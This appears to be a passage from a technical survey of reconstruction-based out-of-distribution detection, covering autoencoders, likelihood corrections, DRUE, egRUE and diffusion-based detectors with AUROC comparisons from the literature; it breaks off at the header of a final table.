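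Training an autoencoder on complex data does not necessarily stop it from rebuilding simpler, unfamiliar inputs well. Particle physicists use autoencoders to search for unusual jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. An autoencoder trained on ordinary jets, known as QCD jets, can pick out jets from top quarks, which have more structure. But *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021) reports that one trained on top jets still rebuilt QCD jets better than top jets, even when the images had the same number of nonzero pixels. *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (2022) describes the same one-sided result and calls a detector symmetric if it works in both directions. Swapping the ID and OOD data therefore helps test whether a detector responds to novelty or to complexity.

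A decoder can rebuild some features of an unfamiliar image well and others poorly. In *The model is the message* (2025), an autoencoder trained on photographs of Mars rebuilt a picture of sunflowers with the right shapes, brightness and contrast, but in Martian colors. The depth decoder of Hornauer and colleagues behaved similarly. With a grayscale camera, neither detector would be able to use the color errors.

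### The same failure in generative models

The complexity problem also appears in deep generative models, which can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to new images like those they were trained on. These models learn a probability distribution over inputs, so a low probability should reveal an unfamiliar input. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, an invertible network that computes the exact likelihood of an image. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits used to encode one color value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. An image has 3,072 color values, so Glow encoded the average SVHN image in about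 3,300 fewer bits.

A VAE and PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, had the same problem. The VAE is directly linked to reconstruction because reconstruction error is one of the two terms in its loss. As with the jets, the effect occurred in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced the effect to complexity. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and its likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. They then proposed a correction that subtracts the compressed size of the image, L(x), also in bits per dimension:

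S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 3.6 after lossless compression, while an image of a house number takes 2.4 and 2.0. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's gives scores of −0.1 and 0.4, so the house number now looks more suspicious. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. It helped less when the OOD images were about as complex as the ID images. Against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736.

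Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that such corrections can fail on VAEs, which they saw rebuild OOD images surprisingly well. Their alternative works one input at a time. The VAE first computes its loss L as usual. The detector then freezes the decoder and adjusts the encoder by gradient descent until the loss on this one input stops falling. The score is the improvement:

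regret(x) = L(x) before adjustment − L(x) after adjustment

The encoder's first output for a familiar input should already be close to the best one, so adapting the encoder improves the result less than it would for an unfamiliar input, even one that was reconstructed well at first. The decoder has to stay fixed because it can fit any image if it is allowed to adapt. When Xiao and colleagues let it adapt along with the encoder, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195.

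The table gives the AUROC of three scores for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. CelebA contains faces and LSUN contains indoor and outdoor scenes.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Complexity correction (PNG) | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| Single-color images | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.974 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |

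The complexity correction failed on noise because noise barely compresses. The VAE needed only 1.86 bits per dimension more for noise than for CIFAR-10, and the subtraction more than canceled this gap. Likelihood regret had no such failure, but it scored about 0.7 on faces and scenes, so it would still miss many OOD images. It also needs repeated gradient steps for every input, which is a lot of computation for a small device.

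Newer models also tend to assign higher density to simple images. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model, including diffusion models, and found simple images near the top in nearly all of them. The exception was the image encoder DINOv2, and they attribute its different ranking to the low resolution of CIFAR-10. Training on complex data didn't reverse the order. When they trained iGPT, a model that predicts pixels in sequence, on one complex image, its ranking had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of iGPT trained on the full dataset. A complexity correction similar to that of Serrà and colleagues didn't remove the pattern either, as the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with a ranking by compressed size.

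Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each input with a stored collection of ID examples and adds more noise the less the input resembles them. The added noise lowers the input's likelihood. The method works even when the model receives only noise in place of the image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with the stored examples.

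### How wide should the bottleneck be?

A narrower bottleneck seems likely to stop a decoder from rebuilding unfamiliar inputs too well. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, varied the width from 2 units to 798, slightly more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. They trained each autoencoder on one digit and treated the other nine as OOD. The table shows the AUROC of the reconstruction error for three of the digits.

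| Width | Trained on 0 | Trained on 1 | Trained on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.872 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.827 |
| 64 | 0.944 | 0.998 | 0.696 |
| 798 | 0.905 | 0.998 | 0.652 |

For the digit 2, the best width was 4, and wider networks rebuilt the other digits too well. For the digit 1, width made no difference, probably because a 1 is a single stroke and every other digit is more complex. The best width therefore depends on the data, and finding it by AUROC requires OOD examples, which a designer may not have. The AUROC also did not fall steadily as width increased; for the digit 0, it rose from 0.854 at a width of 128 to 0.954 at 256.

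A bottleneck that is too narrow causes the opposite error, in which familiar inputs score high. In the example of the line x = y, the point (3, 1) would get a squared error of 2 even if it were a normal reading, while (100, 100) gets zero. In photographs, grass, hair and printed text are familiar but full of fine detail that a narrow layer cannot hold. Yamaç and colleagues describe the extreme case as a network that keeps only what all familiar classes have in common. When they repeated the experiment of Bouman and Heskes on the digits 4, 5 and 7, using the other digits as OOD data, widening the latent space from 2 to 9 dimensions raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893.

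With an attached decoder, the designer cannot freely choose the width, only which layers the decoder reads, because the task network has already determined what its features retain. DRUE addresses the detail lost in those layers by comparing two reconstructions.

### Adding a distance in latent space

The point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its position on the line is far from any training point. Denouden and colleagues therefore added a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance, which also serves as a feature-space detector in its own right. If z is the latent vector of an input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training data's latent vectors, the distance is

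D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance D_M measures how many standard deviations z lies from the mean, allowing for correlations between dimensions. The combined score is α · D_M + β · (reconstruction error). Each weight is one divided by the standard deviation of its term on held-out ID data, which puts both terms on the same scale.

Suppose the averages of the training pairs have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The pair (100, 100) has an average of 100, which is (100 − 2.5) / 1.5 = 65 standard deviations from the mean, so the combined score easily flags it. The pair (3, 1) has an average of 2, which is only a third of a standard deviation from the mean, and its score still comes mostly from the reconstruction error.

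At the bottleneck width where reconstruction error worked best, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. The largest gain was for the digit 8, from 0.778 to 0.836. For the digit 1 the AUROC barely changed, and for 5 it dropped from 0.920 to 0.802. The combined score also worked with wider bottlenecks. For the digit 2 at a width of 16, its AUROC was 0.938, compared with 0.827 for reconstruction error alone. At 798 units, however, it was worse than reconstruction error alone, at 0.599 compared with 0.652.

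These tests used only MNIST, with one familiar digit at a time. With several classes, the latent vectors may form separate clusters, and their common mean can fall in an empty region between them. An OOD input encoded there would have a small Mahalanobis distance. The blend of 0 and 1 found by Bouman and Heskes lay in such a gap between classes, and they warn that distance in latent space does not always help.

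Results on more varied images have been weaker. When Xiao and colleagues tried a latent Mahalanobis score on their CIFAR-10 VAE, the score's AUROC on SVHN was 0.279. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single mean with one learned center per class and combines the distances to these centers with a reconstruction error. The table compares this method's AUROC on near-OOD images with that of a nearest-neighbor score computed on an ordinary classifier's features.

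| ID data | Class centers and reconstruction error | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet | 69.6% | 80.8% |

The comparison reflects the quality of the models' features as well as the scores. The VAE classified only 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 77.1% for the ordinary classifier, so its features were poorer. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classifying images and modeling the familiar region in the same latent space may harm both tasks.

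### Training against good reconstructions elsewhere

Another approach is to change the training so that it also raises the error away from the data. The normalized autoencoder, proposed in 2021, converts the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability, p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Ω, where the constant Ω makes the probabilities sum to one. Raising the probability of the training data then means minimizing

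(average error on training inputs) − (average error on points sampled from p)

Sampled points tend to fall where the error is low. If they lie outside the training data, the second term raises the error there.

The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large particle detectors at CERN, reports in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) that it found this training unstable. Its version instead minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the sampled points and the training data, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. On simulated jets, the new version performed well on a wide range of signals that a standard autoencoder had missed because it rebuilt them too well. The sampling happens only during training, so it adds no computation when the trained autoencoder scores new inputs.

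Yamaç and colleagues use distorted copies of ID inputs in place of sampled points. Their loss rewards the network for turning a distorted copy back into the original and penalizes reconstructions that stay too close to the distorted version. In the tests with degraded photographs, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. The training distortions included artificial blur and noise, which partly explains the gain, but the method also reached 0.946 on rain and 0.967 on underwater images, neither of which was used in training. The gain was much smaller when the OOD inputs were other objects rather than damaged images. On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the AUROC rose only from 0.893 to 0.897.

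Both groups trained the encoder and decoder together or in pairs. Under RUE, the encoder must stay frozen, so such training could change only the decoder. If the encoder had erased the difference between two inputs, training the decoder could not restore it.

### How common are these failures?

Mittag and colleagues say the main limitation of the autoencoder in their 2026 benchmark is that it rebuilds some OOD inputs too well, and they warn against reading its error as the probability that an input is abnormal. Rebuilding OOD inputs too well seems to be less of a problem for tables of measurements than for images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) computed likelihoods with an invertible network on 47 tabular datasets. The network had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, 0.858, and ranked ninth or lower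 on only 6% of the datasets.

Their criterion for a failure is lenient, because it requires that most of the other detectors beat the network and that every one that does so wins by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset, the network's AUROC was below 0.5, but this did not count as a failure because one of the seven detectors that beat it did so by only 0.0002. The high average is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the criterion.

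Kim and colleagues attribute the difference from images to the smaller number of input variables, usually under 100, and the weaker correlations between them. This is encouraging for devices that monitor a few sensors, but the study tested likelihoods rather than reconstruction errors. An autoencoder can extrapolate even with few variables, as in the two-variable example of the line x = y. Sensors that measure the same process are also often strongly correlated, and under that condition an autoencoder can reconstruct a reading like (100, 100) too well to flag it.

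## How can the score separate unfamiliarity from lost detail?

Lost detail usually keeps RUE above zero even on familiar inputs. The amount varies between inputs, so it can change how they are ranked. For example, a familiar eye photograph full of fine blood vessels might score 5 from lost detail alone, while a blurred photograph from an unfamiliar camera scores 3, with 2 from lost detail and 1 from unfamiliarity. The familiar photograph is then ranked as more likely to be out-of-distribution. If lost detail added the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC would not change.

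Xu and colleagues write this as U_R = U_loss + U_real, where U_R is the reconstruction error, U_loss is the part due to lost detail, and U_real is the uncertainty that the score should measure. They set U_loss equal to H(x|m), the entropy of the input x that remains once the features m are known. The equation is only conceptual, because entropy is an average in bits over a whole distribution, while the reconstruction error is a distance for a single input. U_real cannot be calculated from one reconstruction, so each method in this section removes or discounts lost detail indirectly.

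### Comparing two reconstructions

Difference Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimation (DRUE) leaves the input out of the comparison. It reconstructs the input twice, from the last block of the encoder and from the block before it, and measures how far apart the two reconstructions are. Detail that the network discarded before either block is missing from both reconstructions, so most of it cancels. The steps are:

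1. Train the task network as usual.
2. Train a decoder G₁ to rebuild the input from the features z of the penultimate block, minimizing the squared error.
3. Freeze G₁ and put one new block, g₀, in front of it. Train g₀ on the features of the last block, again minimizing the squared error between the input and the final reconstruction.
4. For each new input, compute x̂ = G₁(z) and x̂′ = G₁(g₀(f(z))), where f is the last block of the encoder. The score is ‖x̂ − x̂′‖₁.

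Both reconstructions pass through the same G₁, so any difference between them must come from f and g₀. Two separately trained decoders would also differ because of their random starting weights.

In the earlier three-variable example, the input (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) was reconstructed as (0.9, 0.5, 0.8), for a RUE of 0.7. Suppose this reconstruction is from the last block, and the penultimate block gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.3). DRUE is then 0.5, all of it from the third variable, because both reconstructions make the same error on the first. But if the penultimate block gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.7), DRUE is only 0.1, even though both reconstructions are far from the third variable's true value of 0.2. DRUE therefore misses unfamiliar detail that the network discards early.

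Xu and colleagues explain the score with a first-order expansion. Let Δz = g₀(f(z)) − z be the error made when g₀ rebuilds the penultimate features from the last ones. For small Δz,

x̂′ − x̂ = G₁(z + Δz) − G₁(z) ≈ J · Δz

where J holds the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every feature. If a pixel changes by 5 per unit of one feature and by 0.2 per unit of another, an error of 0.1 in both features changes the pixel by 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. DRUE is thus a feature error translated into pixels, with more weight on the features that G₁ responds to strongly. These are the features that change the picture. They need not be the ones that change the diagnosis, because J contains the derivatives of the decoder and not those of the prediction head. The approximation is also least accurate when Δz is large, as it may be on unfamiliar inputs.

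### Does losing less information improve detection?

The other argument for DRUE comes from information theory. The penultimate reconstruction x̂ is a function of the input x, and applying a function cannot add information. For discrete data it follows that

H(x | x̂′) ≥ H(x̂ | x̂′)

Less information is therefore missing between the two reconstructions than between the input and the deeper reconstruction. This inequality is correct, but it doesn't prove that DRUE detects unfamiliar inputs better. Suppose both decoders output the same gray image for every input. The right-hand side is then zero, the lowest possible value, but every score is also zero, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same happens if the last block discards nothing and g₀ undoes it exactly. Detection depends on whether unfamiliar inputs raise the score by more than it varies among familiar ones, which only an experiment can show.

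Xu and colleagues tested DRUE on their glaucoma classifier, which they had trained on 8,000 eye photographs. They used another 770 as the ID test set. For OOD data, they used the two other collections of eye photographs, PAPILA and ACRIMA, along with CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, a set of magnified skin images. The table gives the AUROC for each OOD dataset.

| Method | PAPILA | ACRIMA | HAM10000 | CIFAR-10 |
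|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRUE | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Posterior network, aleatoric | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Posterior network, epistemic | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Deep evidential classification | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

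Posterior networks and deep evidential classification both output a distribution over class probabilities rather than a single set. Posterior networks compute this distribution from the density of training data around the input in latent space. Their poor results are partly due to a weaker classifier, which labeled 77% of images correctly, compared with 91% for the classifier used with DRUE.

The table has no row for RUE, so it cannot show what the second reconstruction adds, but a smaller test on PAPILA does. The figures after ± give the spread of the results.

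| Decoder | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary decoder on the last block | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.04 |
| One decoder on the penultimate block (G₁) | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| One decoder on the last block, with G₁ frozen inside it | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.68 ± 0.12 |
| Both reconstructions compared (DRUE) | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.08 |

The ordinary decoder on the last block is essentially RUE, and DRUE beats it by 0.01, which is a quarter of DRUE's own spread and so not evidence of better detection. Comparing two reconstructions did improve on the decoder with frozen layers, but mainly by recovering the performance lost to freezing. RUE alone would have beaten the Bayesian neural network by 0.15, so most of DRUE's lead over the other methods comes from using a reconstruction at all. The other three OOD sets have no RUE result for comparison.

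DRUE may have a clearer advantage in its error maps. Xu and colleagues show examples in which DRUE's maps highlight the optic disc and leave out the vessels that dominate RUE's maps, but they did not measure how often this happens. They tested only one architecture and one in-distribution dataset, and they list regression tasks and other architectures as future work.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the prediction

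The Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (egRUE) keeps the single decoder and discounts errors in variables that matter little to the prediction. For each input variable j, Wang and colleagues compute an importance

φ_j = average over training examples x_i of (x_j − x_ij) · ∂h(f(x_i))/∂x_j

This multiplies the distance between the variable's value and its value in a training example by the strength of the prediction's response to that variable. The absolute importances, scaled to sum to one, give the weights, and the score is the weighted sum of the reconstruction errors:

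ω_j = |φ_j| / Σ_k |φ_k|  and  egRUE(x) = Σ_j ω_j |x_j − x̂_j|

In the three-variable example, the errors are 0.1, 0 and 0.6. With weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), egRUE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.13. The first variable contributes just over half of the score, compared with a seventh under RUE. If the weights were (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the score would be 0.43, because the prediction would rely most on the third variable, which is badly rebuilt.

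As defined here, the gradients depend only on the training examples. For a fixed output, φ_j is therefore a_j · x_j − b_j, where a_j and b_j are averages that a designer can compute in advance and store. This is convenient on a small device, but the weights then describe how the network responds near its training data, and it may respond differently to an unfamiliar input.

A variable with no influence on the prediction gets a weight of zero. That is sensible for finding wrong predictions, but it makes the score risky to use for finding unfamiliar inputs, because it would not detect a fault in a sensor the network ignores. Wang and colleagues also carry over an error bound from RUE to egRUE, but their proof divides by the smallest weight, so the bound is not finite when any weight is zero.

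The weighted errors can also serve as an explanation. In one lung cancer screening case, the model wrongly predicted cancer for a 71-year-old man with an otherwise healthy record. The egRUE score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the variable "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much he smokes. In a separate study, five medical experts agreed with wrong predictions on blood cells in 12 of 30 answers, even though they had seen the uncertainty score. Seeing the egRUE map as well tended to lower their confidence in wrong predictions with high scores, but had a mixed effect on those with low scores.

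For OOD detection, Wang and colleagues used retinal scans and microscope images of blood cells as ID data. They paired each with three OOD sets: images of the same classes from another source, images of new classes, and chest X-rays.

| ID data | OOD data | egRUE | Ensemble of networks | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | Same classes, other source | 0.961 | 0.739 | 0.674 |
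| | New diseases | 0.977 | 0.497 | 0.386 |
| | Chest X-rays | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.826 |
| Blood cells | Same classes, other source | 0.997 | 0.847 | 0.657 |
| | Bone marrow cells of new classes | 0.946 | 0.943 | 0.884 |
| | Chest X-rays | 0.998 | 0.798 | 0.670 |

On bone marrow cells, egRUE and the ensemble are practically tied. egRUE detected familiar cell types from another source almost perfectly, but its AUROC was lower on new cell types. This suggests that egRUE responds strongly to how an image was made, including the staining and the microscope. A hospital that wants alarms only for new kinds of cells would get many unwanted alarms after changing its equipment.

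None of these OOD results include plain RUE, so whether the weights help or hurt OOD detection remains untested. Wang and colleagues compare egRUE with RUE only on prediction error, where egRUE did better on all four of their datasets. Its correlation with the classifier's loss was 0.10 higher than RUE's for lung cancer, 0.06 higher for colorectal cancer and 0.04 higher for retinal scans. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For lung cancer, the standard deviation was 0.15 for egRUE and 0.12 for RUE. On colorectal cancer, softmax entropy had a higher correlation than either, at 0.70.

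The weighting adds little time. One prediction with its egRUE score took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 for softmax entropy, 10.3 for the ensemble and 12.5 for Monte Carlo dropout.

### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

A more radical way to avoid errors from lost pixel detail is to stop rebuilding pixels. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) starts from two conditions under which reconstruction error is a valid sign of unfamiliarity. The decoder must be able to rebuild every familiar input, and the latent vector of the input under test must lie in the region that familiar inputs occupy. If both hold, the decoder turns the latent vector into something familiar, so an unfamiliar input gets a large error. If the latent vector lies outside that region, an unfamiliar input can get a small error. For example, an autoencoder without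 additive constants in its layers rebuilds an all-black image perfectly, because its output is all zeros whenever its input is.

The conditions conflict because compressing the latent space until familiar inputs fill it makes unfamiliar inputs easy to recognize, but leaves too little room to reconstruct detailed images. Zhou therefore reconstructed features from the classifier's penultimate layer instead of images. These features hold mostly the information needed to tell the classes apart. The resulting score is no longer computed in the input space, though it follows the same logic.

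The encoder in this design is a single linear layer followed by softmax, so the latent vector is a set of class probabilities. Ordinary classification training pushes one class probability toward 1 for familiar inputs, which keeps them in a small part of the latent space. One decoder rebuilds the features from the logits, and another rebuilds the logits from the probabilities. Each decoder has to restore only what one layer discarded, much as g₀ in DRUE has to undo only the last block. The final score is the product of three probabilities, which come from comparing the two reconstruction errors and the largest class probability with their values on held-out familiar images.

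Comparing features directly causes a new problem, because classifiers tend to produce smaller activations on unfamiliar images, and small vectors tend to have small errors. Zhou divides the error by the length of the original vector:

distance(v, v̂) = ‖v − v̂‖ / ‖v‖

If a familiar feature vector has length 10 and an error of 1, its normalized distance is 0.1. An unfamiliar one with length 2 and an error of 0.5 has a smaller raw error but a larger normalized distance, 0.25.

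The table starts with an earlier image autoencoder and shows the effect of each change. The ID data are CIFAR-100 and the OOD data are crops from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when 95% of ID images are accepted.

| Change, added to those above | AUROC | OOD images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image | 89.2% | 42.0% |
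| Rebuild features instead | 36.7% | 99.5% |
| Normalize the distance | 98.6% | 5.9% |
| Use class probabilities as the latent space | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Rebuild layer by layer | 91.3% | 0.2% |
| Keep the probabilities in the score from collapsing to zero | 99.4% | 1.5% |

Normalizing the distance made by far the largest difference. The 0.2% in the paper's abstract comes from a version with an AUROC of only 91.3%, and the two figures cannot both be exact. If 95% of ID images pass along with 0.2% of OOD images, the AUROC is at least 0.95 × 0.998, or 94.8%. Most OOD scores in that version lie very close to zero, and a coarse grid of thresholds may have distorted the AUROC. The last row has no such inconsistency, so it is the better guide to what the method achieved.

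The results depended on the classifier. To make its predictions more certain, Zhou trained it without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. This lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 78% to 77% for a Wide-ResNet, but from 77% to 72% for a DenseNet. With the DenseNet, the detector also performed worse than competing methods on several OOD sets. As in RUE, the decoders don't change the classifier's predictions, but the detector works best with a classifier trained for it.

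### Enclosing the familiar region without crushing it

Orglmeister and colleagues returned to rebuilding the image in 2025 and tried to relax the trade-off that Zhou had identified. Their VAE classifies an input by its distance d_k to a learned center for each class k, using the logit

l_k = −(d_k / α)^β

With α and β both set to 2, as in the paper's experiments, the slope of this function is d_k/2. The pull toward the center is 0.25 at a distance of 0.5, and 2 at a distance of 4. Training therefore pulls distant latent vectors back toward the center but barely moves those already near it. The vectors near the center can stay distinct from each other, which the decoder needs to rebuild different images.

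The detector measures reconstruction error with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce in a separate pretrained network. The VAE blurred familiar and unfamiliar images alike with squared error, but with LPIPS it kept more of the content, and its reconstructions of unfamiliar images looked more clearly wrong. The detector scales this error and the distance to the class centers by their ranges on held-out in-distribution data, then takes the larger of the two. An input is therefore suspicious if it is far from the class centers or if the decoder reconstructs it poorly.

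The new classification rule raised the AUROC on near-OOD images from 71.7% to 76.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 49.9% to 67.3% for ImageNet, compared with the earlier VAE that the method extends. On MNIST, the AUROC fell slightly, from 92.3% to 91.4%. The comparison used only the distance-based score and a latent space with one twenty-fourth of the input's dimensions.

The full method worked well on data from a camera on a commuter train. The familiar classes were people and trains, and the OOD images were 5,001 regions that an automatic detector had wrongly proposed as objects. The VAE reached an AUROC of 88.8%, among the best of the methods tested, and classified 99.5% of the familiar images correctly. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute these results to the similarity of the images, since the camera always records people and trains from the same angles. Many devices with a fixed camera work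 under such conditions. Unlike RUE, the method replaces the task network, so it can't protect an existing one.

### Feeding the reconstruction back into the network

Lost detail is harmless if it doesn't change the prediction. In *Securing Deep Learning Models with Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kühne, März and Gühmann therefore run the task network twice, once on the input and once on its reconstruction from a stand-alone autoencoder. If the two predicted classes differ, the system rejects the prediction. A classifier needs no threshold for this comparison, and blurred details cause a rejection only if they change the predicted class.

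On handwritten digits with strong added noise, the two predictions agreed for 77.3% of the images, and only 1.4% of those were wrong. A threshold on reconstruction error that accepted 90% of the training images would have rejected every noisy image. Comparing predictions still unnecessarily rejected 14.8% of the images, since their original predictions were right.

Agreement is reassuring only when it is unlikely to happen by chance, so Kühne and colleagues recommend at least six classes. But more classes don't guarantee success. They tested recordings of pen strokes for the ten digits, with one of the two coordinates reversed in time. The system accepted 60% of these recordings, and 73% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

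For regression, the estimated error is the difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a constant fitted on normal data. Kühne and colleagues tested this on the temperature of a simulated exhaust catalyst. The average gap between estimated and actual error was 0.63 on normal data and 0.67 with 10 °C of noise on the input temperature, but it doubled to 1.26 when the input temperature signal arrived two seconds late. An autoencoder can probably reconstruct a delayed signal well because it still looks like a normal one, and both predictions would then give the same wrong value.

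In *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, also from 2021, Wu, Goodman and Ermon repeated the loop several times. They trained a classifier together with one decoder that can rebuild the input from any layer. The system picks a layer at random, decodes its activations, feeds the result back into the classifier and repeats. The predictions vary with the layers picked, and the score is the entropy of the predicted classes across runs. If nine of ten runs predict one class and the tenth another, the entropy is 0.33, and if they split evenly between two classes, it is 0.69.

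With MNIST as the ID data, the decoded network had an AUROC of 0.81 on pictures of clothing and 0.89 on faces, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 for Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout lowered accuracy on MNIST to 91.3%, while the decoded network kept 97.5%. With faces as the ID data, the decoded network had the higher AUROC, but it was only 0.65 on handwritten digits, which look nothing like faces. When Wu and colleagues left all people with hats out of the training data, the AUROC on them was 0.60. Disagreement between predictions can reveal a fragile decision, but a network can also give the same answer each time to an input unlike anything in its training data.

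### Adding noise and removing it

In all these methods, the layers of a network determine which detail is lost. A diffusion model lets the designer choose how much to destroy. It is a network trained to remove noise from images, usually in order to generate new ones. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, turned it into a detector that adds noise to the input, removes it again and compares the result with the original at several noise levels. At noise level t, the model receives

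x_t = α_t x + β_t ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise, α_t shrinks as the noise grows and β_t rises. The denoiser D returns its best guess at the clean image, and the error is ‖D(x_t, t) − x‖². With little noise, the denoiser can restore almost any image, familiar or not. With a lot of noise, it has to invent most of the image, and even a familiar one comes back changed.

Using several noise levels lets the score account for the detail normally lost at each. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) takes the input's error at each level, subtracts the average error of familiar images at that level, and divides by the standard deviation of those images' errors. Suppose familiar images have an average error of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002 at low noise, and 0.20 with 0.05 at high noise. An input with errors of 0.016 and 0.22 is 3 standard deviations above average at low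 noise but only 0.4 at high noise, although the second error is much larger.

This corrects for the average loss at each level but not for differences between images. Javid and colleagues prove that, for an ideal denoiser trained on ID data,

(average OOD error) − (average ID error) = B + M

Here B is the lowest average error any denoiser can reach on OOD images minus the lowest any can reach on ID images. M is the average squared distance between the outputs of the two denoisers that reach those errors, measured on noisy OOD images. M is never negative and measures unfamiliarity, while B reflects detail that noise has made unrecoverable. This makes the split that Xu and colleagues had in mind precise, but only for averages over datasets, not for single images. For example, if the lowest errors are 5 on ID images and 2 on OOD images, B is −3. If M is 1, the ID denoiser has an average error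 of 3 on OOD images, lower than its 5 on ID images.

SVHN's house numbers produce this reversal for models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. In both cases, M offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage that house numbers had from being easy to denoise. But Graham and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, so the reversal depends on how a detector reconstructs and compares images. The same method reached only 0.462 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

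### Adding the sensitivity of internal features

DUO adds a signal that can remain useful when the reconstruction error is misleading. Suppose familiar data consist of the values −1 and +1, and the unfamiliar value is 0. The best denoiser then outputs tanh(α_t x_t / β_t²), which lies between the two familiar values and approaches one of them as x_t moves away from 0. Take α_t = 0.6 and β_t = 0.8, and suppose the random noise is zero. The familiar value 1 becomes 0.6 and is reconstructed as 0.51, an error of 0.49. The unfamiliar value 0 is reconstructed as 0, with no error. But 0 fits −1 and +1 equally well, so a small change in the input changes the output more there, with a slope of 0.94 compared with 0.69 at the familiar point.

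Javid and colleagues measure this sensitivity in an intermediate layer of the denoiser, because later layers can weaken it before it reaches the output. For each noisy image, DUO does the following:

1. Shift the image slightly in 32 random directions, both forward and backward, and record how the features change.
2. Find the directions in feature space along which they change most, and add up the strength of the top three.
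3. Average the result over three noise levels, after standardizing it on ID data.
4. Combine it with the standardized reconstruction error as a weighted sum.

Choosing the layer requires a stand-in for OOD data. DUO uses rotated and flipped ID images and picks the layer whose sensitivity best distinguishes them from the originals. It then keeps the noise levels at which the sensitivity of ordinary ID images varies least relative to its average. The shifts account for nearly all the computation. Shifting both ways along 32 directions at three noise levels takes 192 passes through the network, and the reconstruction error takes five more.

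The main benchmark covers all 12 ID-OOD pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the faces of CelebA, with 500 ID and 500 OOD images for each pairing. The table also includes EigenScore, which estimates how uncertain the denoiser's guess is in different directions, and GEPC, which checks whether the denoiser behaves consistently when an image is transformed. Javid and colleagues measured the times on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor.

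| Method | Average AUROC | Network passes per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
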